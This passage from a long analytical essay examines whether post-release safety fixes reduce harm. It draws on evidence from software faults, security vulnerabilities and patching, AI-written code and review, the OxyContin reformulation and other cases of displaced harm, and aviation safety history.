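| Once in about 1,600 years or longer | 61.6% | 2.9% |
| Once in about 16 to 500 years | 37.0% | 43.3% |
| Once in 5 years or less | 1.4% | 53.7% |

More than half of the failures that users experienced came from 1.4% of the faults. *Software reliability* likewise reports that, in an experiment that ran software repeatedly on random inputs, failure rates varied widely enough from fault to fault to invalidate many of the popular models.

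Adams concluded that fixing rare faults in advance is often not worth the trouble. Suppose 10,000 computers run a program all year, and each would meet a certain fault once in 5,000 years. Installing the repair on every computer prevents two failures a year. If the repair breaks something on one computer in 1,000, it causes 10 failures at once, as many as the original fault would have caused in five years. Adams thought most of the benefit came from removing a few common faults early in a program's life. Once a program had been in use long enough, he thought typical users would usually do better to install a repair only after running into the problem.

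When software is released cautiously, a small group of early users will find most of the faults that matter for ordinary use. With 100 users, a fault that each would meet once every 1.6 years shows up within about a week, while one that each would meet once every 5,000 years takes about 50 years. Wide release mainly reveals additional faults that hardly matter.

Testing may also find the common faults before release. Cobb and Mills calculate from Adams's figures that tests drawn at random from the ways people are expected to use a program improve its reliability 21 times as efficiently as tests that try to cover every path through the code. They were promoting their own method of writing software, which includes random tests of this kind. But their example of an IBM typewriter is impressive. Its software, written with some of the same ideas, had millions of users and no reported failure in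 more than six years.

Cobb and Mills also write that Adams traced most failures to earlier attempts at repair. That is hard to reconcile with Yin and colleagues' figures, unless the faults that repairs introduced showed up in use much more often than other faults.

### Do security holes run out?

The number of rare faults left in a program matters much more for security than for everyday reliability, because attackers search for them. A security hole, or vulnerability, is a fault that lets someone misuse a program, for example to read another person's files. Ordinary users seldom trigger one by accident, so people usually have to look for holes to find them. A hole that a typical user would meet once in 5,000 years can threaten every user on the day an attacker finds it.

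Eric Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), doubted that finding and publishing holes reduces that number enough to be worthwhile. Suppose a well-meaning researcher finds a hole. If she publishes it along with a repair, attackers learn of it too and carry out P break-ins on computers that lack the repair. If she keeps quiet, there is a chance p that an attacker finds the same hole. In that case there are S break-ins while it remains secret and another P once it becomes public. Publishing reduces break-ins only if:

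p × (S + P) > P

Suppose publishing a security hole leads to 100 break-ins, while keeping quiet leads to 125 if an attacker finds the hole and none otherwise. Publishing then reduces the average number of break-ins only if the chance that an attacker finds the hole is above 80%. If the program has a practically endless supply of holes, the chance that an attacker will find this particular one is tiny. At 10%, keeping quiet leads to an average of 12.5 break-ins, compared with 100 from publishing.

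Rescorla looked for signs that programs were running out of undiscovered holes. He used a public database of vulnerabilities and followed four programs, including Windows NT 4.0, with 111 known holes, and Solaris 2.5.1, with 106. None of the four showed a clear decline in the rate at which people found holes. He then grouped holes by the year in which they first appeared in a program, from 1997 to 2000, and found a clear decline only for the 1999 group. When he pooled all the data and ignored biases that exaggerate the decline, he estimated that the number of holes halved in roughly three years, but he couldn't rule out that there was no decline at all.

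Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine* (2006), reached a more hopeful conclusion with better data on a single system. They studied 7.5 years and 15 versions of OpenBSD, a free operating system whose developers put security first. They searched the old source code by hand to find when each of 140 security holes first appeared. Eighty-seven were already there when the study period began in May 1998, and people reported 58 of those in the first half of the period and only 28 in the second.

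The decline was slow. Half of the old holes that people eventually reported had gone unreported for more than 2.6 years. Ozment and Schechter tried seven reliability models, and the only one that fitted well implied that about two thirds of the old holes had been found. Ozment's earlier paper, *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, estimated a faster decline that began sooner, but Ozment later added a note telling readers to use the slower estimate.

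Holes in newer code offset much of the improvement. Ozment and Schechter list the number and age of the holes found after each release. After the first seven releases, people found 55 old holes and 18 in newer code. After the last seven, they found 29 old holes and 31 in newer code. Reports of old holes fell by 47%, but reports of all holes fell by only 18%.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. OpenBSD's decline became statistically significant only after six years, and Rescorla had only about three years of data on two of his four programs. He had nearly seven on Windows NT and Solaris, however, so short records can't fully explain the difference. OpenBSD's developers may also have searched harder for holes than other developers did. *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, a longer follow-up by Shi, Zou and colleagues, covers OpenBSD from 1998 to 2020 and Firefox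 from 2011 to 2020. Both became less vulnerable as they aged, but newer code was not necessarily more secure than older code had been.

All of these studies count reports, and people report more holes when they search more. A drop in reports could therefore mean that a program has fewer holes or that fewer people are working on it. Ozment and Schechter had no measure of how hard people were looking at OpenBSD, so some of the decline could reflect fading interest. Clark, Frei and colleagues (2010), in *Familiarity Breeds Contempt*, analysed a decade of vulnerabilities and concluded that circumstances outside the software affect the rate of discovery much more than its quality does. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, found that the number of security repairs to Mozilla's software rose and fell in proportion to the number of people making them.

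Rescorla's argument also depends on holes being found in random order. When he defended the paper on a mailing list, Thor Lancelot Simon replied that in his experience other people were likely to find the same bugs as he did. Rescorla agreed that this was an open question. Ariel Waissbein told him that the real benefit comes when security researchers study their mistakes and solve a whole class of them. OpenBSD's developers did something like this when they randomised where programs store data in memory. This makes many holes less dangerous, including undiscovered ones, but a count of individual holes would not show the improvement.

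### People who install repairs late

A repair must not only last but also reach users. When a developer publishes a patch (a repair that users install), attackers can compare the old and new versions of the program and often work out what was wrong. Anyone who hasn't installed the patch may then be in more danger than before it came out.

Suppose 1,000 offices use a program with a hole that only a few attackers know about, and those attackers break into 10 offices a year. The developer publishes a patch, and 900 offices install it at once. The other 100 take a year. During that year every attacker learns of the hole, and they break into 30 of the 100. The patch has then prevented 9 break-ins among the quick offices and added 29 among the slow ones, a displaced share of about 320%. It prevents 10 break-ins in each later year, so by the end of the third year it has prevented as many as it added.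 But the slow offices suffered all the extra break-ins and get only a tenth of the later benefit.

The patch looks better if knowledge of the hole was going to spread anyway. Rescorla cites an estimate that attackers keep a hole to themselves for only about a month on average. If others learn of it before a patch exists, all 1,000 offices are exposed instead of 100.

A delay in patching matters most just after a hole is published. According to a study that Rescorla cites, the total number of attacks on a hole grows roughly with the square root of the time since its publication, so a quarter of the first year's attacks come in the first 23 days and half in the first three months. Yet Rescorla found that many computers still lacked a patch months after its release. Installing one takes staff time and can mean shutting a system down, which is harder for a hospital than for someone with a laptop.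 He recommended automatic updates, which help people who would otherwise install patches late. A company that runs the software on its own servers can repair it for all its users at once.

### Code written by AI

AI tools can add faults faster as well as remove them faster. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a software company whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 of doubling each engineer's output with AI within a year. By April 2026, average output, measured in pull requests (proposed changes to the code), had risen from 21 to 44 a month per active developer, and the company labelled about 90% of them as written by AI. Its total number of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold.

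The share of changes that undid an earlier change fell slightly. This is reassuring about the rate of serious mistakes, but the number of mistakes still grew. At the level of AI use reached in April 2026, the researchers estimate that each developer made 1.8 times as many changes as before and 1.4 times as many reversals. Bug fixes grew 2.6-fold, perhaps because AI was helping developers clear old faults or because there were more new faults to fix. The researchers didn't have the records to tell which.

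Reversals also reveal only mistakes that somebody notices quickly. The study ended ten months after the company announced its goal, but half of OpenBSD's old security holes took more than 2.6 years to find. If holes in AI-written code take as long, most of them would still have been hidden when the study ended. He and colleagues say their measures miss many defects and that they can't rule out a loss of quality.

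Meanwhile, people at the company were checking less of the code. The share of changes that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a human fell from about 39% to 21%. The share reviewed automatically rose from about 19% to 84%. If the automated reviewers are as good as the people they replaced, the quality of review has not fallen, but researchers have only begun to test them.

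Human review has also declined elsewhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations and found traces of AI in 17% of changes by mid-2026. People were typically about 8 percentage points less likely to review these changes than others. Reviewers' comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level for changes made with AI, and to 46% for the rest.

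*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that in open-source projects, 67.5% of the changes made with AI came from contributors who didn't own the code they were changing. Most changes made with AI were accepted without explicit review. Yin and colleagues found that the programmers and reviewers behind wrong repairs often knew too little about the code, and contributors who use AI to change code they don't own may also know too little about it. But an AI tool can read the whole file before changing it, which a hurried newcomer might not do.

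### Whether the supply is shrinking

The formula for remaining faults shows how much AI would have to speed up fault-finding to keep the number from growing. The program that settled at 357 faults gained 100 new ones a year. If its developers start to produce 3.1 times as much code with as many faults per line as before, the number of faults will eventually reach about 1,100 unless people and their tools also find faults 3.1 times as fast. The increase might not matter much for everyday reliability, since most of the extra faults would rarely show up, but it could matter a great deal for security.

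AI tools that search for holes and write repairs in bulk could provide that speed. Old code would benefit most, because nobody is adding faults to it. In the example with 1,000 faults and no new code, raising b tenfold would uncover 970 in the first year instead of 295. Such tools also weaken Rescorla's argument for keeping holes secret. If attackers can run a similar search, they are much more likely to find the same hole, so secrecy protects fewer people.

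The evidence so far suggests that security holes in old code slowly run out when people keep looking for them, and that AI has sharply increased the amount of new code in at least one company. None of these studies measures both how fast faults enter a program and how fast people remove them from that same program, so they can't show which is faster.

Even if the search for faults keeps up, users will have more patches to install. In the example with 3.1 times as much new code, the developers would have to issue about 390 repairs a year instead of 125 to keep the number of faults level. If the same share of those repairs closes security holes, an office that always updates a month late would face about three times as many published holes at any one time. AI could therefore leave the slowest users with more break-ins even if it made the software itself no worse, or improved it.

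## When a safety fix moves harm to other people or products

A security patch can protect the offices that install it quickly while exposing those that don't. The fourth premise in the case for learning from release is that repairs move little or no harm this way. To test that, researchers have to measure harm from the repaired product and everywhere else the harm might have gone. They have come closest to doing so in studies of a painkiller, antidepressants, cars and crime, with results ranging from almost no displacement to more than 100%.

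### The reformulation of OxyContin

Purdue Pharma designed OxyContin, a strong opioid painkiller, to release oxycodone over 12 hours. People who wanted a high crushed the pills, then snorted or injected the whole dose at once. In August 2010, without public notice, Purdue replaced the pill with one that turned gummy when crushed. *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes* (Alpert, Powell and Pacula, 2018) reports that OxyContin misuse then fell by about 40% in four years. Over the same period, heroin deaths rose from 1.0 to 3.4 per 100,000 Americans.

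The timing could be a coincidence, so Alpert and colleagues compared states. In surveys from 2004 to 2009, the share of people who had misused OxyContin in the past year ranged from 0.26% in Illinois to 1.15% in Rhode Island. If the new pill pushed people towards heroin, heroin deaths should have risen most where misuse had been most common, and they did. Before 2010, a state's OxyContin misuse rate was almost unrelated to its heroin death rate. By 2013, each extra percentage point of earlier misuse was associated with about 2.5 more heroin deaths per 100,000 people. Misuse of painkillers in general didn't predict a rise in heroin deaths, and heroin prices didn't fall faster in the states with the most OxyContin misuse.

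Alpert and colleagues estimate that the reformulation of OxyContin explains up to 80% of the growth in heroin deaths between 2010 and 2013. That figure relies on a comparison with a hypothetical country where nobody had misused OxyContin, and no state's misuse rate was close to zero.

Evans, Lieber and Power (2018), in *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*, searched the years 2009 to 2011 for the month in which each trend changed most clearly. For heroin deaths it was September 2010, the month after the reformulation. Shipments of oxycodone stopped rising in the third quarter of 2010, while none of the seven other opioids they checked showed a significant downturn then. A general crackdown on painkillers would probably have affected those drugs too.

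### How much of the harm moved

Evans and colleagues conclude that a heroin death replaced each opioid death that the reformulated pill prevented, which is a displaced share of 100%. But they base this on finding no statistically significant change in the trend of heroin and opioid deaths combined, which also fits a somewhat lower or higher share. In three of the four groups of states they compared, combined deaths grew more slowly after the reformulation.

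The ratio can be very unstable, as it is in Alpert and colleagues' estimates. The table gives the change in yearly deaths per 100,000 people by 2013 for each extra percentage point of earlier OxyContin misuse, and the displaced share calculated from those changes.

| What the estimate adjusts for | Heroin deaths added | Other opioid deaths prevented | Displaced share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed differences between states, national trends | 2.2 | 1.1 | 200% |
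| Also population and unemployment | 2.8 | 0.3 | about 930% |
| Also drug policies and misuse of other painkillers | 3.6 | none | cannot be calculated |

None of the figures for prevented deaths is statistically distinguishable from zero, so dividing by them could give almost any ratio. Some deaths also involved both kinds of drug and are counted under each. The net effect is a better guide. Alpert and colleagues found no sign that total overdose deaths fell, though their estimates were too imprecise to rule out a modest change either way.

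The results look much worse over a longer period. *The Evolving Consequences of OxyContin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses* (Powell and Pacula, 2020) extended the comparison of states to 2017. From 2013, deaths from fentanyl, a cheap and very potent synthetic opioid, also rose fastest in states where OxyContin misuse had been most common. Cocaine deaths then rose in the same pattern, but almost all of the increase was in deaths that also involved synthetic opioids. Powell and Pacula think that people who moved to illegal drugs enlarged the market, and that dealers met the demand by mixing in fentanyl. Some of the later victims may never have misused OxyContin.

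Powell and Pacula estimate that the reformulation of OxyContin added 1.7 overdose deaths per 100,000 people in 2013 and 11.6 in 2017. In a country of about 325 million, the 2017 figure is roughly 38,000 deaths, more than half of all American overdose deaths that year. That is a lot to attribute to one change in one pill. Like the 80% estimate, these figures depend on a comparison with a hypothetical country without OxyContin misuse, as Powell and Pacula acknowledge. If fentanyl reached the high-misuse states first for some unrelated reason, their method would wrongly attribute the resulting deaths to the reformulation.

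Purdue's change might still have helped in the long run by keeping new people from becoming addicted. Powell and Pacula found no sign of this in treatment centre records. First-time admissions rose faster in states where misuse had been more common before the change.

### Did people move to heroin or to other pills?

Critics accept that misuse moved, but dispute where it went. Other companies sold oxycodone pills that people could still crush. Zhang and Guth (2021), in *The OxyContin Reformulation Revisited*, separated OxyContin sales from competitors' sales using records that The Washington Post had obtained through a court order. OxyContin made up only 3% of the oxycodone pills sold from 2006 to 2012, or about 20% after adjusting for pill strength. In the metropolitan areas most exposed to the reformulation, extra sales of other oxycodone replaced 55% to 68% of the lost OxyContin sales.

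Zhang and Guth found that earlier OxyContin use predicted later heroin deaths only when they left the use of other oxycodone out of the analysis. They argue that earlier researchers therefore blamed OxyContin for the effects of its competitors.

Their own evidence has gaps. No national survey covered misuse of generic oxycodone, so they used answers about Percocet and two similar brands, reasoning that people call many oxycodone pills "Percs". In their main analysis, the link between these other pills and heroin deaths wasn't statistically significant either. When they measured OxyContin misuse over the past year, as Alpert and colleagues had, a link with heroin deaths reappeared at state level. They say they can't rule out that some people switched to heroin.

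Lundstrom, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing the effects of decreasing prescription opioid shipments*, tried to use dates to separate the explanations for West Virginia's shift from prescription to illegal opioids among overdose deaths. The number of oxycodone and hydrocodone pills shipped to the state peaked about a year after the reformulation, and the shift fits that peak better than it fits the reformulation date. But when they measured shipments by strength instead of number, the peak came in late 2012 and fit worse than the reformulation date. Even if falling shipments were the main cause, harm still moved from one drug to another, though mainly because of a broader cut in supply.

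In 2020 a panel of FDA advisers voted 20 to 7 that reformulated OxyContin had meaningfully reduced snorting and injecting, according to Fierce Pharma's *Purdue Pharma's reformulated OxyContin may not curb opioid abuse, FDA panel says*. But the panel saw no clear evidence of fewer overdoses or deaths, as the Los Angeles Times' *Revamped OxyContin hasn’t curbed abuse and overdoses, experts say* (2020) reported. This may be partly because people can still swallow too many pills. *Reframing the Overdose Crisis* notes that most Canadian opioid deaths did not involve snorting or injecting pills.

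Zhang and Guth found that, after the reformulation, OxyContin sales rose in places where misuse of other oxycodone had been common. They suggest that doctors there were moving patients to the pill that was harder to abuse, a benefit few people had looked for.

### Warnings on antidepressants

A warning can move harm elsewhere even when nobody is trying to misuse anything. In 2003 the FDA began warning that antidepressants might make some young people suicidal, and it soon required a boxed warning on the label. In the trials behind this decision, about 4% of young patients on the drugs had suicidal thoughts or behaviour, compared with 2% of those on placebo. No patients in these trials died by suicide. The FDA wanted doctors to watch young patients on antidepressants more closely, not to stop treating them.

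In a 2024 Health Affairs review, Stephen Soumerai and colleagues concluded that the warnings had backfired. They found 34 studies of what happened afterwards and relied on the 11 with the strongest designs. Only one measured whether doctors monitored patients more closely, and it found no increase. Several found that fewer young people saw a doctor about depression, received a diagnosis or took antidepressants. Others found more poisonings with psychiatric drugs and more suicides.

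If the warnings caused all this, the displaced share could be well above 100%, because the intended benefit is hard to find. But the evidence that the warnings were the cause is weaker for deaths than for treatment. The studies compare trends before and after the warnings, so anything else that changed at about the same time could bias the results. A sudden drop in prescriptions just after a warning has few other plausible causes, whereas suicide rates depend on many things. American youth suicides also kept rising in the 2010s, when antidepressant prescriptions to young people were increasing again.

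The poisoning figures are disputed too. An earlier study used them as a proxy for suicide attempts, but Catherine Barber and colleagues objected that they were a poor measure and that other national data showed no such rise. The evidence that the warnings reduced treatment is fairly strong, but it is uncertain how many deaths, if any, resulted.

### Drivers who feel safer

Evans and colleagues compare the OxyContin result with a claim about cars. In 1975 Sam Peltzman, the economist who had studied delays in drug approval, examined the safety equipment that American law had begun to require, such as seat belts. Engineering studies implied that road deaths would have been 20% higher without it. Peltzman found that the rules hadn't reduced deaths. He reasoned that drivers who are less likely to die in a crash have less reason to drive carefully. His figures over time suggested that fewer people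 died inside cars but more pedestrians died, which would make the displaced share about 100%.

Later work on seat belts mostly points the other way. In 2003 Alma Cohen and Liran Einav used records of how many people wore belts in each American state. They studied the changes in belt wearing that followed new seat belt laws, because a simple comparison of belt use and deaths would be misleading when people may buckle up more where the roads are dangerous. Wearing belts reduced total deaths, and they found no significant evidence that it made drivers more careless. More careless driving should have increased deaths among pedestrians and cyclists, who get no protection from a driver's belt.

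Seat belts saved fewer lives than the government had estimated. Careless driving could explain a small part of that gap, since a study that finds no significant effect can't rule out a slight one. The gap may also exist because the most reckless drivers are the least likely to obey a seat belt law. Peltzman's mechanism may well exist, but it seems to cancel far less than the whole benefit of seat belts.

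### Crime that mostly stays prevented

In 2009, Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers reviewed 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention, which makes crimes harder or riskier to commit, for example with better locks, lighting or cameras. They found surprisingly little displacement, given that criminals seem the group most likely to get around a safety measure. The evaluations gave them 574 chances to see whether crime had moved, and it had in 26% of cases. In 27%, crime also fell in places or among targets that the measure didn't cover.

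Those percentages measure how often crime moved, not how much moved. Only 13 evaluations had enough data on neighbouring areas for Guerette and Bowers to estimate the amount, and in those the displaced share tended to be below 100%.

Evaluators usually look at nearby streets and similar crimes, so they could easily miss a burglar who drives to another town or takes up fraud. Still, the result makes sense if many crimes depend on a tempting opportunity. Someone who would steal an unlocked bicycle on the way home may not look for another if it is locked. Offenders may also not know exactly where the cameras end, which would explain why the benefits spread.

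### What makes displacement likely

Where people switch from one product to another, the displaced share depends on two quantities:

displaced share = share who switch × (danger of the substitute / danger of the original)

A small minority of users can cancel the whole benefit of a safety fix if they switch to something much more dangerous. Suppose 100 people stop misusing a drug with a 1% yearly risk of death. This prevents an average of one death a year. If 20 of them switch to a drug with a 5% risk, that causes an average of one death a year, so the displaced share is 100%. If the substitute has a 2% risk, the share is 40%.

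How many people switch to another product after a safety fix depends partly on whether they still want what the original gave them, as people addicted to OxyContin did. Alpert and colleagues cite a survey of 153 users in treatment, in which a third had replaced OxyContin with other drugs, mostly heroin, and only 3% had stopped using drugs altogether. These were probably among the heaviest users, so the figures may not apply to all users. Alpert told the American Economic Association that treating addiction might work better than disrupting the supply of a single drug.

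People can also switch only if a substitute is within reach. By 2010 heroin was far cheaper than it had been in the 1980s, and in many suburbs dealers delivered it by car. Evans and colleagues grouped states by how much oxycodone and how much heroin people used before the reformulation. Where both were common, combined heroin and opioid deaths rose slightly faster afterwards. Where oxycodone was common but heroin was not, the growth in deaths slowed, and the difference between the two groups is unlikely to be due to chance. Zhang and Guth's findings suggest that generic pills were an even closer substitute. Making those pills uncrushable too would have removed that substitute, but it might have led more people to use heroin.

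Whether anyone notices displaced harm depends on what they count and for how long. A company that tracked only OxyContin would have seen less snorting and injecting and concluded that the reformulation had worked. A researcher who counted all overdoses until 2013 would have seen little net change, but one who continued until 2017 might have seen a large increase. Overdose deaths also leave out harms such as hepatitis C, which spreads through shared needles. *OxyContin reformulation and drug-related-arrest rates, property-related crimes, child maltreatment* examines a wider range of outcomes, including food pantry use.

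These conditions apply differently to accidents and to deliberate misuse. Nobody wants an accident, so when a company strengthens a scooter's brake cable, nobody looks for another way to cause one. But riders still need to travel, so a costly repair or a frightening recall notice could lead some of them to go back to mopeds. The antidepressant warnings may have done harm in this way, because depressed teenagers still needed treatment and some apparently got none. A repair that users barely notice, such as a better cable at the same price, gives them little reason to switch or to ride faster.

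In deliberate misuse, the person often wants exactly what the fix blocks. An addicted user, a determined burglar or someone seeking an AI model's help with a crime has a reason to try another pill, house or model. A company's count of blocked attempts to misuse its own product therefore isn't a measure of how much harm it prevented. Measuring that requires finding out what those people did next.

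## Whether accident rates fall faster than use grows: aviation

Even if a repair lasts and moves no harm elsewhere, injuries can rise because more people use the product. The fifth premise is that the harm rate falls faster than use grows, or at least that total harm is lower than it would have been under delay. People who believe this often point to flying, where investigators study crashes closely and the risk has fallen greatly. Yearly deaths took much longer to fall. They rose steeply in the first years of flight, and on American airlines they were about the same in the mid-1990s as in the early 1950s.

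### The first pilots

The New York Times' *Aeroplane Victims Now Number 100* (1911) counted one death in 1908, four in 1909, 32 in 1910 and 63 by the middle of October 1911. The count doesn't include hours flown, so it doesn't show whether flying was becoming more dangerous. The newspaper said one reason for the rise was that only the fittest had dared to fly at first, but by 1911 many amateurs were trying it.

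The American airmail left better records. The Post Office flew letters in its own planes from August 1918 to September 1927, and 34 of its roughly 200 pilots died in crashes, according to USPS's *Airmail History in Pictures, 1918–1928*. Air Mail Pioneers' *Fatalities in the Line of Duty* gives the date of every death, including those of mechanics and other staff, and Aviation's *Development of Air Transport Activities* (1929) gives the miles flown each year. The table combines the deaths and mileage on the assumption that the mileage years ended in June, as the government's fiscal years did.

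| Year to June | Miles flown | Deaths | Miles per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1919 | 160,000 | 3 | 53,000 |
| 1920 | 549,000 | 9 | 61,000 |
| 1921 | 1,555,000 | 17 | 91,000 |
| 1922 | 1,538,000 | 1 | 1,538,000 |
| 1923 | 1,591,000 | 4 | 398,000 |
| 1924 | 1,523,000 | 4 | 381,000 |
| 1925 | 2,077,000 | 2 | 1,038,000 |

Between 1919 and 1921 the death rate per mile fell by 42%, but mileage grew almost tenfold, so deaths rose from 3 to 17. The next year pilots flew almost exactly as far, and only one person died. That was partly luck, as the following years show, but the death rate still fell from one per 78,000 miles in the first three years to one per 612,000 in the next four.

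Other figures make the improvement look even larger. Atlas Obscura's *The Pilots Who Risked Their Lives to Deliver the Mail* puts the 1919 rate at one death per roughly 115,000 miles, perhaps because it counts only pilots. An official review, *Transportation and communication in the United States 1925*, reports one fatal accident in about 2.5 million miles. That is a 22-fold difference, but it depends on a year with only one fatal accident, which could easily have had three.

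### Why airmail deaths fell

In July 1919 the Post Office fired two pilots who had refused to take off in bad weather, and the others went on strike. According to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission, the settlement required managers at the airfield to check the weather and decide whether it was safe to fly. HistoryNet writes that taking this decision away from officials in Washington made a significant difference, and puts 20 of the deaths before 1920. But the dated list has only five pilots before 1920, and 31 of the 34 died after the strike, so the new rule clearly wasn't enough, though it may have helped.

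Deaths fell sharply only in the summer of 1921, after several other changes. *The memoirs of Will H. Hays* (Hays, 1955) describes a safety campaign during his time as Postmaster General. The Post Office forbade pilots to fly in bad weather and required planes to be in perfect mechanical order before take-off. It also closed almost every side route, which kept total mileage from growing. Pilots still completed 94% of their scheduled miles, up from 85%.

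The Post Office also withdrew the J.L.6, an all-metal plane it had expected to be safe from fire. Seven of the 17 deaths in the year to June 1921 were in J.L.6s, so withdrawing the plane could explain a large part of the decline. By November 1921, ten radio stations were transmitting weather forecasts along the transcontinental route. Officials quoted in *Air mail completes year without a single fatality* (1922) credited pilots who had come to know their routes better. A chain of beacons across the country came too late to explain the first decline, but it helped pilots fly a third of their miles at night in 1925 with so few deaths.

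Some of this knowledge could have come without flying the mail. Smithsonian magazine's *Crash Course* reports that before the service began, the Army major in charge asked for a delay to get planes with larger fuel tanks. The Postmaster General refused because he had already told the press the starting date. Seven months later the Post Office opened a route to Chicago with the DH-4, a converted bomber that had ten accidents in 12 days. An inspection then found poor materials and a faulty design, and engineers eventually made almost 20 major changes. An equally thorough inspection before the route opened might have found many of the same faults.

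A new operator could also lose much of what earlier pilots had learned. In February 1934, President Roosevelt cancelled the airlines' mail contracts over suspected favouritism and gave the work to the Army. Army pilots were used to flying in daylight and good weather, and their aircraft were obsolete. Baltazar, in *Airmail Comes of Age*, counts 66 crashes and 12 deaths before private airlines resumed the work. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *June 1, 1934* puts the distance the Army flew at 1.5 million miles, which works out to one death per 125,000 miles. That is about the rate Atlas Obscura gives for 1919.

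Passenger airlines had setbacks too. According to Time (1940), American airlines flew 21 million passenger-miles (one passenger carried one mile) for each passenger death in 1935, but only 10 million in 1936 and 12 million in 1937, so the risk roughly doubled. By 1938 the risk was back to its 1933 level, and in 1939, when nine passengers died, airlines flew 82 million passenger-miles per death. One or two crashes could change a year's rate that much, so longer periods are a better guide.

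### Four decades of growth

Savage (1999) found in *Aviation Deregulation and Safety in the United States* that passenger-miles on American airlines grew almost 35-fold between the early 1950s and the mid-1990s. Yearly passenger deaths were about 110 at both ends of the period, averaging as many as 200 in the early 1960s and as few as 60 in the 1980s. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Table 2-9* covers later years, and Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents 1958–2025* (February 2026) covers Western-built jets worldwide. The table compares growth in use with changes in the rate and yearly count.

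| Airlines and period | Growth in use | Change in rate | Yearly count |
|---|---|---|---|
| American, early 1950s to mid-1990s | 35-fold | deaths per passenger-mile down 97% | about 110 deaths, then about 110 |
| American, 1991–95 to 2006–10 | 1.5-fold | fatal accidents per mile down 67% | 3.2 fatal accidents, then 1.6 |
| Worldwide jets, 2005 to 2025 | 1.5-fold | fatal accidents per flight down 77% | about 9 fatal accidents, then 3 |

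In the first period, a 97% fall in the rate only just kept deaths level. In the later periods, traffic grew more slowly, so much smaller falls in the rate cut the number of accidents by half or more.

The 97% figure also slightly overstates how much safer flying became. The average trip grew from just over 500 miles to almost 1,000, but a longer trip is hardly riskier than a short one because most of the danger is in taking off and landing. The number of trips grew about 18-fold, so the risk per trip fell by about 94%. Crashes also became easier to survive, as the average accident killed 80% of the passengers on board in the 1950s but less than 40% by the mid-1990s.

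### Compared with driving

A steady number of aviation deaths may be a good result if people would otherwise have travelled by more dangerous means. According to Savage's figures, cars killed 12.8 people per billion passenger-miles in the late 1980s and airlines killed 0.27. At those rates, flying reduces total deaths if at least about 2% of air travel replaces driving.

Savage used this comparison to judge the deregulation of American airlines, which began in 1978. He estimated that new airlines, financial pressure and the use of smaller planes led to 9 to 12 extra deaths in the air each year. But an earlier study by Savage and Lance Bylow found that lower fares and more frequent flights reduced driving by 2.2%, which prevented 200 to 300 road deaths a year. The road figure is uncertain because it comes from a statistical model of car travel. Even if it were ten times too high, deregulation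 would still have prevented about twice as many deaths as it caused.

This is strong evidence that cheaper flying lowered total harm, but the result depends on flying being far safer than driving by then. That wasn't true in the early airmail years, when sending a letter by train instead would have put no pilot at risk.

### Recent figures

In a 2024 paper, Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated the risk of death each time a passenger boards a flight, counting both accidents and deliberate attacks. MIT News' *Study: Flying keeps getting safer* reports that the worldwide risk fell from 1 in 350,000 in 1968–77 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–22, a 39-fold improvement. The risk fell by about 7% a year, and at that pace yearly deaths fall as long as boardings grow by less than about 7.5% a year. Airbus expects passenger traffic to grow by about 3.6% a year in the long run, so if both trends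 continue, deaths should fall by almost 4% a year.

Airbus counts three fatal accidents in 35.2 million jet flights in 2025, or 0.09 per million, compared with four and a rate of 0.12 in 2024. The 2025 count excludes the Boeing 787 that crashed in June, because investigators had not yet established the cause. That crash killed 260 people, about three quarters of the deaths in the fatal jet accidents Airbus describes for that year. If it is included, both years had four fatal accidents and the rate hardly changed.

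Some deaths connected with flying never appear in crash statistics. Barnett and Reig Torra estimate that about 4,760 people died between March 2020 and December 2022 because passengers caught Covid-19 on planes. In the American part of the estimate, most of the victims were people infected after the flight, rather than passengers. By comparison, the paper's risk figures imply roughly 1,000 deaths from crashes and attacks worldwide over the five years to 2022.

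### Learning from crashes or better aircraft

The overall decline in accident rates doesn't show how much airlines learned from crashes, because aircraft, training and regulation were also changing. Savage found that accidents per departure on large American airlines stopped falling around 1980 and stayed level until the mid-1990s. Airlines gained a great deal of experience in those years and investigators had more crashes to study, but the same jets made up most of the domestic fleet and air traffic control had hardly changed. Savage thinks this lack of technological change is the main reason progress stopped.

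In the late 1970s, flying with a small commuter airline was at least six times as risky as flying with a large airline. Regulators tightened the safety rules for commuter airlines in 1978, and the airlines replaced many piston-engined planes with larger turboprops. By the mid-1990s the risk per passenger was only about 20% to 46% higher than on large airlines, depending on how one counts stops along the way. Savage attributes most of the improvement to the larger planes, which the airlines needed to carry more passengers. In this case, growth made flying safer by bringing in better equipment, whether or not anyone learned from the extra crashes.

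Airbus makes a similar case for successive generations of jets. The rates in the table are averages over ten years.

| Generation | First in service | Main change | Fatal accidents per million flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1952 | early jets with dials and gauges | 2.45 |
| Second | 1964 | better autopilots | 1.11 |
| Third | 1980 | electronic displays and navigation | 0.14 |
| Fourth | 1988 | computers that limit dangerous manoeuvres | 0.04 |

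The first two rates date from around 1981 and 2008, the last years with enough flights to calculate them, so the table compares different periods as well as different planes. The last two rates cover the same ten years, so comparing them is fairer. But airlines that can afford newer jets may also have better-trained crews and safer airports. Airbus planes made 79% of fourth-generation flights, so the company has an interest in the result. The fourth-generation figure also omits the 787 that crashed.

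The effects of better planes and of learning from crashes are hard to separate because designers use what investigators find. The computers in fourth-generation jets are meant to prevent pilots from losing control, which had been a common cause of crashes. Airbus reports no fatal loss-of-control accident in a fourth-generation jet in the past decade. It also credits regulation, training and safety culture with part of the overall improvement.

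Barnett and Reig Torra divided countries into three groups by safety record. In 2018–22, passengers in the worst group were 36.5 times as likely to die per boarding as those in the best. Older planes may account for some of that gap, but probably not all of it, since airlines everywhere can buy the same models.

### Warnings of high ground

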